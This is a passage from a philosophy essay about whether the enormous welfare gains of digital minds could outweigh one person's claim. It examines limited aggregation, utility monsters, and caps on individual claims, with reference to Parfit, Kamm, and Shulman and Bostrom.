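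Parfit accepts some asymmetries between suffering and happiness but doesn't think they justify restricting the ceiling to good lives. The example of the growing civilization supports his view. A defender of the restriction can avoid the result by treating suffering as a separate concern that nobody should offset against good years, but then she can't say whether a mostly happy civilization is good at all.

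### One grave claim against many small ones

A defender can let every good year count in full and still deny that small gains to different minds add up. Many people think a doctor should save one person's life rather than cure any number of headaches, but that she may let one person die to save a thousand others from paralysis. Frances Kamm and Alex Voorhoeve have defended views of this kind, known as limited aggregation.

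On such a view, each person affected has a claim, and the more that person stands to gain or lose, the stronger the claim is. A claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. The agent adds up the claims that count and ignores the rest.

Under limited aggregation, it matters who lives the good years. The table shows three ways to divide a billion good days, or about 2.7 million years.

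| Who gains | Gain for each | Do the claims count against the woman's? |
|---|---|---|
| A billion minds | One day | No |
| 55,000 minds | About 50 years | Yes, and together they may defeat it |
| One super-beneficiary | 2.7 million years | Yes, and it may be the stronger claim |

If we simply add up years, the three rows are equivalent, and accepting is better in each because 2.7 million is above the highest permissible rate. Under limited aggregation, the agent should refuse in the first row, which protects the woman more strongly than parity does. In the other two rows, limited aggregation gives no reason to think that parity lasts as the gain grows.

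The view works best as an account of what the agent should do, not of which outcome is better. Many claims to 50 years might defeat the woman's claim, even more claims to 20 years might defeat those, and so on down to claims to a single day, which can't defeat hers. If "defeats" meant "is better than", betterness would not be transitive.

One can also doubt that anyone has an opposing claim when the good years belong to minds that will exist only if the agent accepts, since none of them will exist to complain if she refuses. But Beard and Kaczmarek report that Parfit, in a paper published after his death, treated coming into existence with a good life as a benefit. On that view, refusing denies somebody a benefit. The doubt doesn't arise for minds that already exist, and Shulman and Bostrom point out that faster hardware could give extra subjective years to an existing digital mind that had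 been running slowly.

### One monster or a crowd

Discussions of super-beneficiaries sometimes miss the difference between the second and third rows. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* separates individual from collective outweighing. Shulman and Bostrom count copying among the routes to super-beneficiaries, but copying shows only that digital minds could together have more welfare than humans, not that any one of them would be a super-beneficiary. The post's author also doubts that the most intense possible pleasure differs from one conscious mind to another. If it doesn't, a super-beneficiary's extra welfare would have to come from a very long life or more time at peak pleasure, not from pleasures more intense than any human could have.

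Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, similarly contrasted Nozick's utility monster with a vast population of people whose lives are barely worth living. For the monster's gains to outweigh the wretchedness of billions, its life would have to be millions of times as much worth living as that of anyone we know, and Parfit thought we could not imagine such a life even dimly. He called the vast population "another Utility Monster", one that we can easily imagine. Limited aggregation handles such a population well when each member gains little, but it offers no protection against a single being with enormous gains.

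Digital minds make the single monster easier to imagine, because its enormous welfare could come from living a very large number of ordinary good years. At a million times human speed, it could live 2.7 million such years in less than three calendar years. Copying makes it less clear whether there is one being or many. If a million copies of a mind gain a day each, they have a million tiny claims if they are separate beings, but one claim to about 2,700 years if they are the same being.

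### A ceiling on each being's claim

The defender could block the single monster by limiting how much any one being's claim can count. If each good year again counts for one unit, the limit might be 100 units, the value of a century of good life. A super-beneficiary that would gain a billion years would then have a claim of 100 units, well below the lowest permissible rate. But 10,001 such beings would have claims totaling 1,000,100 units, above the highest rate, and copying could produce that many quickly.

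Capping the combined claims of all digital minds would close this gap. But the ten-thousandth mind would then lose most of its claim because of what other digital minds stood to gain, while a human in the same position would keep hers.

Another way to close the gap is to make the woman's claim so strong that a claim of 100 units doesn't count against it. Then no number of super-beneficiaries could defeat it, but neither could any number of humans who stood to lose their whole lives. An agent who could either free one captive or save a million children from a fatal disease would have to free the captive, which is very hard to believe. The defender can reply that the woman's claim has this strength only against people who would violate her themselves. That is close to Nozick's constraint, which already rules out accepting even if there is no ceiling.

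The ceiling of 100 units applies to everyone, but in practice it would affect only digital minds, since hardly any human could gain more than a century. Shulman and Bostrom take from Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky the principle that two beings with the same functionality and conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever their minds run on. The ceiling is compatible with this principle because a super-beneficiary differs from a human in how much it can experience, not only in what it is made of.

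Shulman and Bostrom suggest a more demanding test, which is whether we could endorse the same treatment of non-digital minds in similar circumstances. Suppose there is only enough of a drug to treat one of two patients. It would give one patient another century of life and the other, who has unusual genes, ten thousand years. Many people would toss a coin and not think they had wronged the patient with more to gain. So a ceiling on claims to benefits need not be unfair. Shulman and Bostrom also object that if every agent's preferences had an equal say, a digital thermostat might count for as much as a complex mind. A ceiling avoids this objection because it sets only a maximum, so a thermostat's claim could still be tiny or nothing.

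Suffering is again the difficulty. For a mind that runs a thousand times faster than a human, one calendar year of agony lasts a thousand years. If its complaint could count for no more than a century of agony, the last nine hundred years would add nothing to it. The defender can apply the ceiling only to gains, but then a long life has the same problem as a large civilization. Suppose that one year in every hundred of a digital mind's life is bad enough to subtract one unit, and that its good years can count for at most a hundred units in total. After about ten thousand years, the bad years would cancel those hundred units, and the mind would have no claim to such a long life, even if it had been glad of every century.
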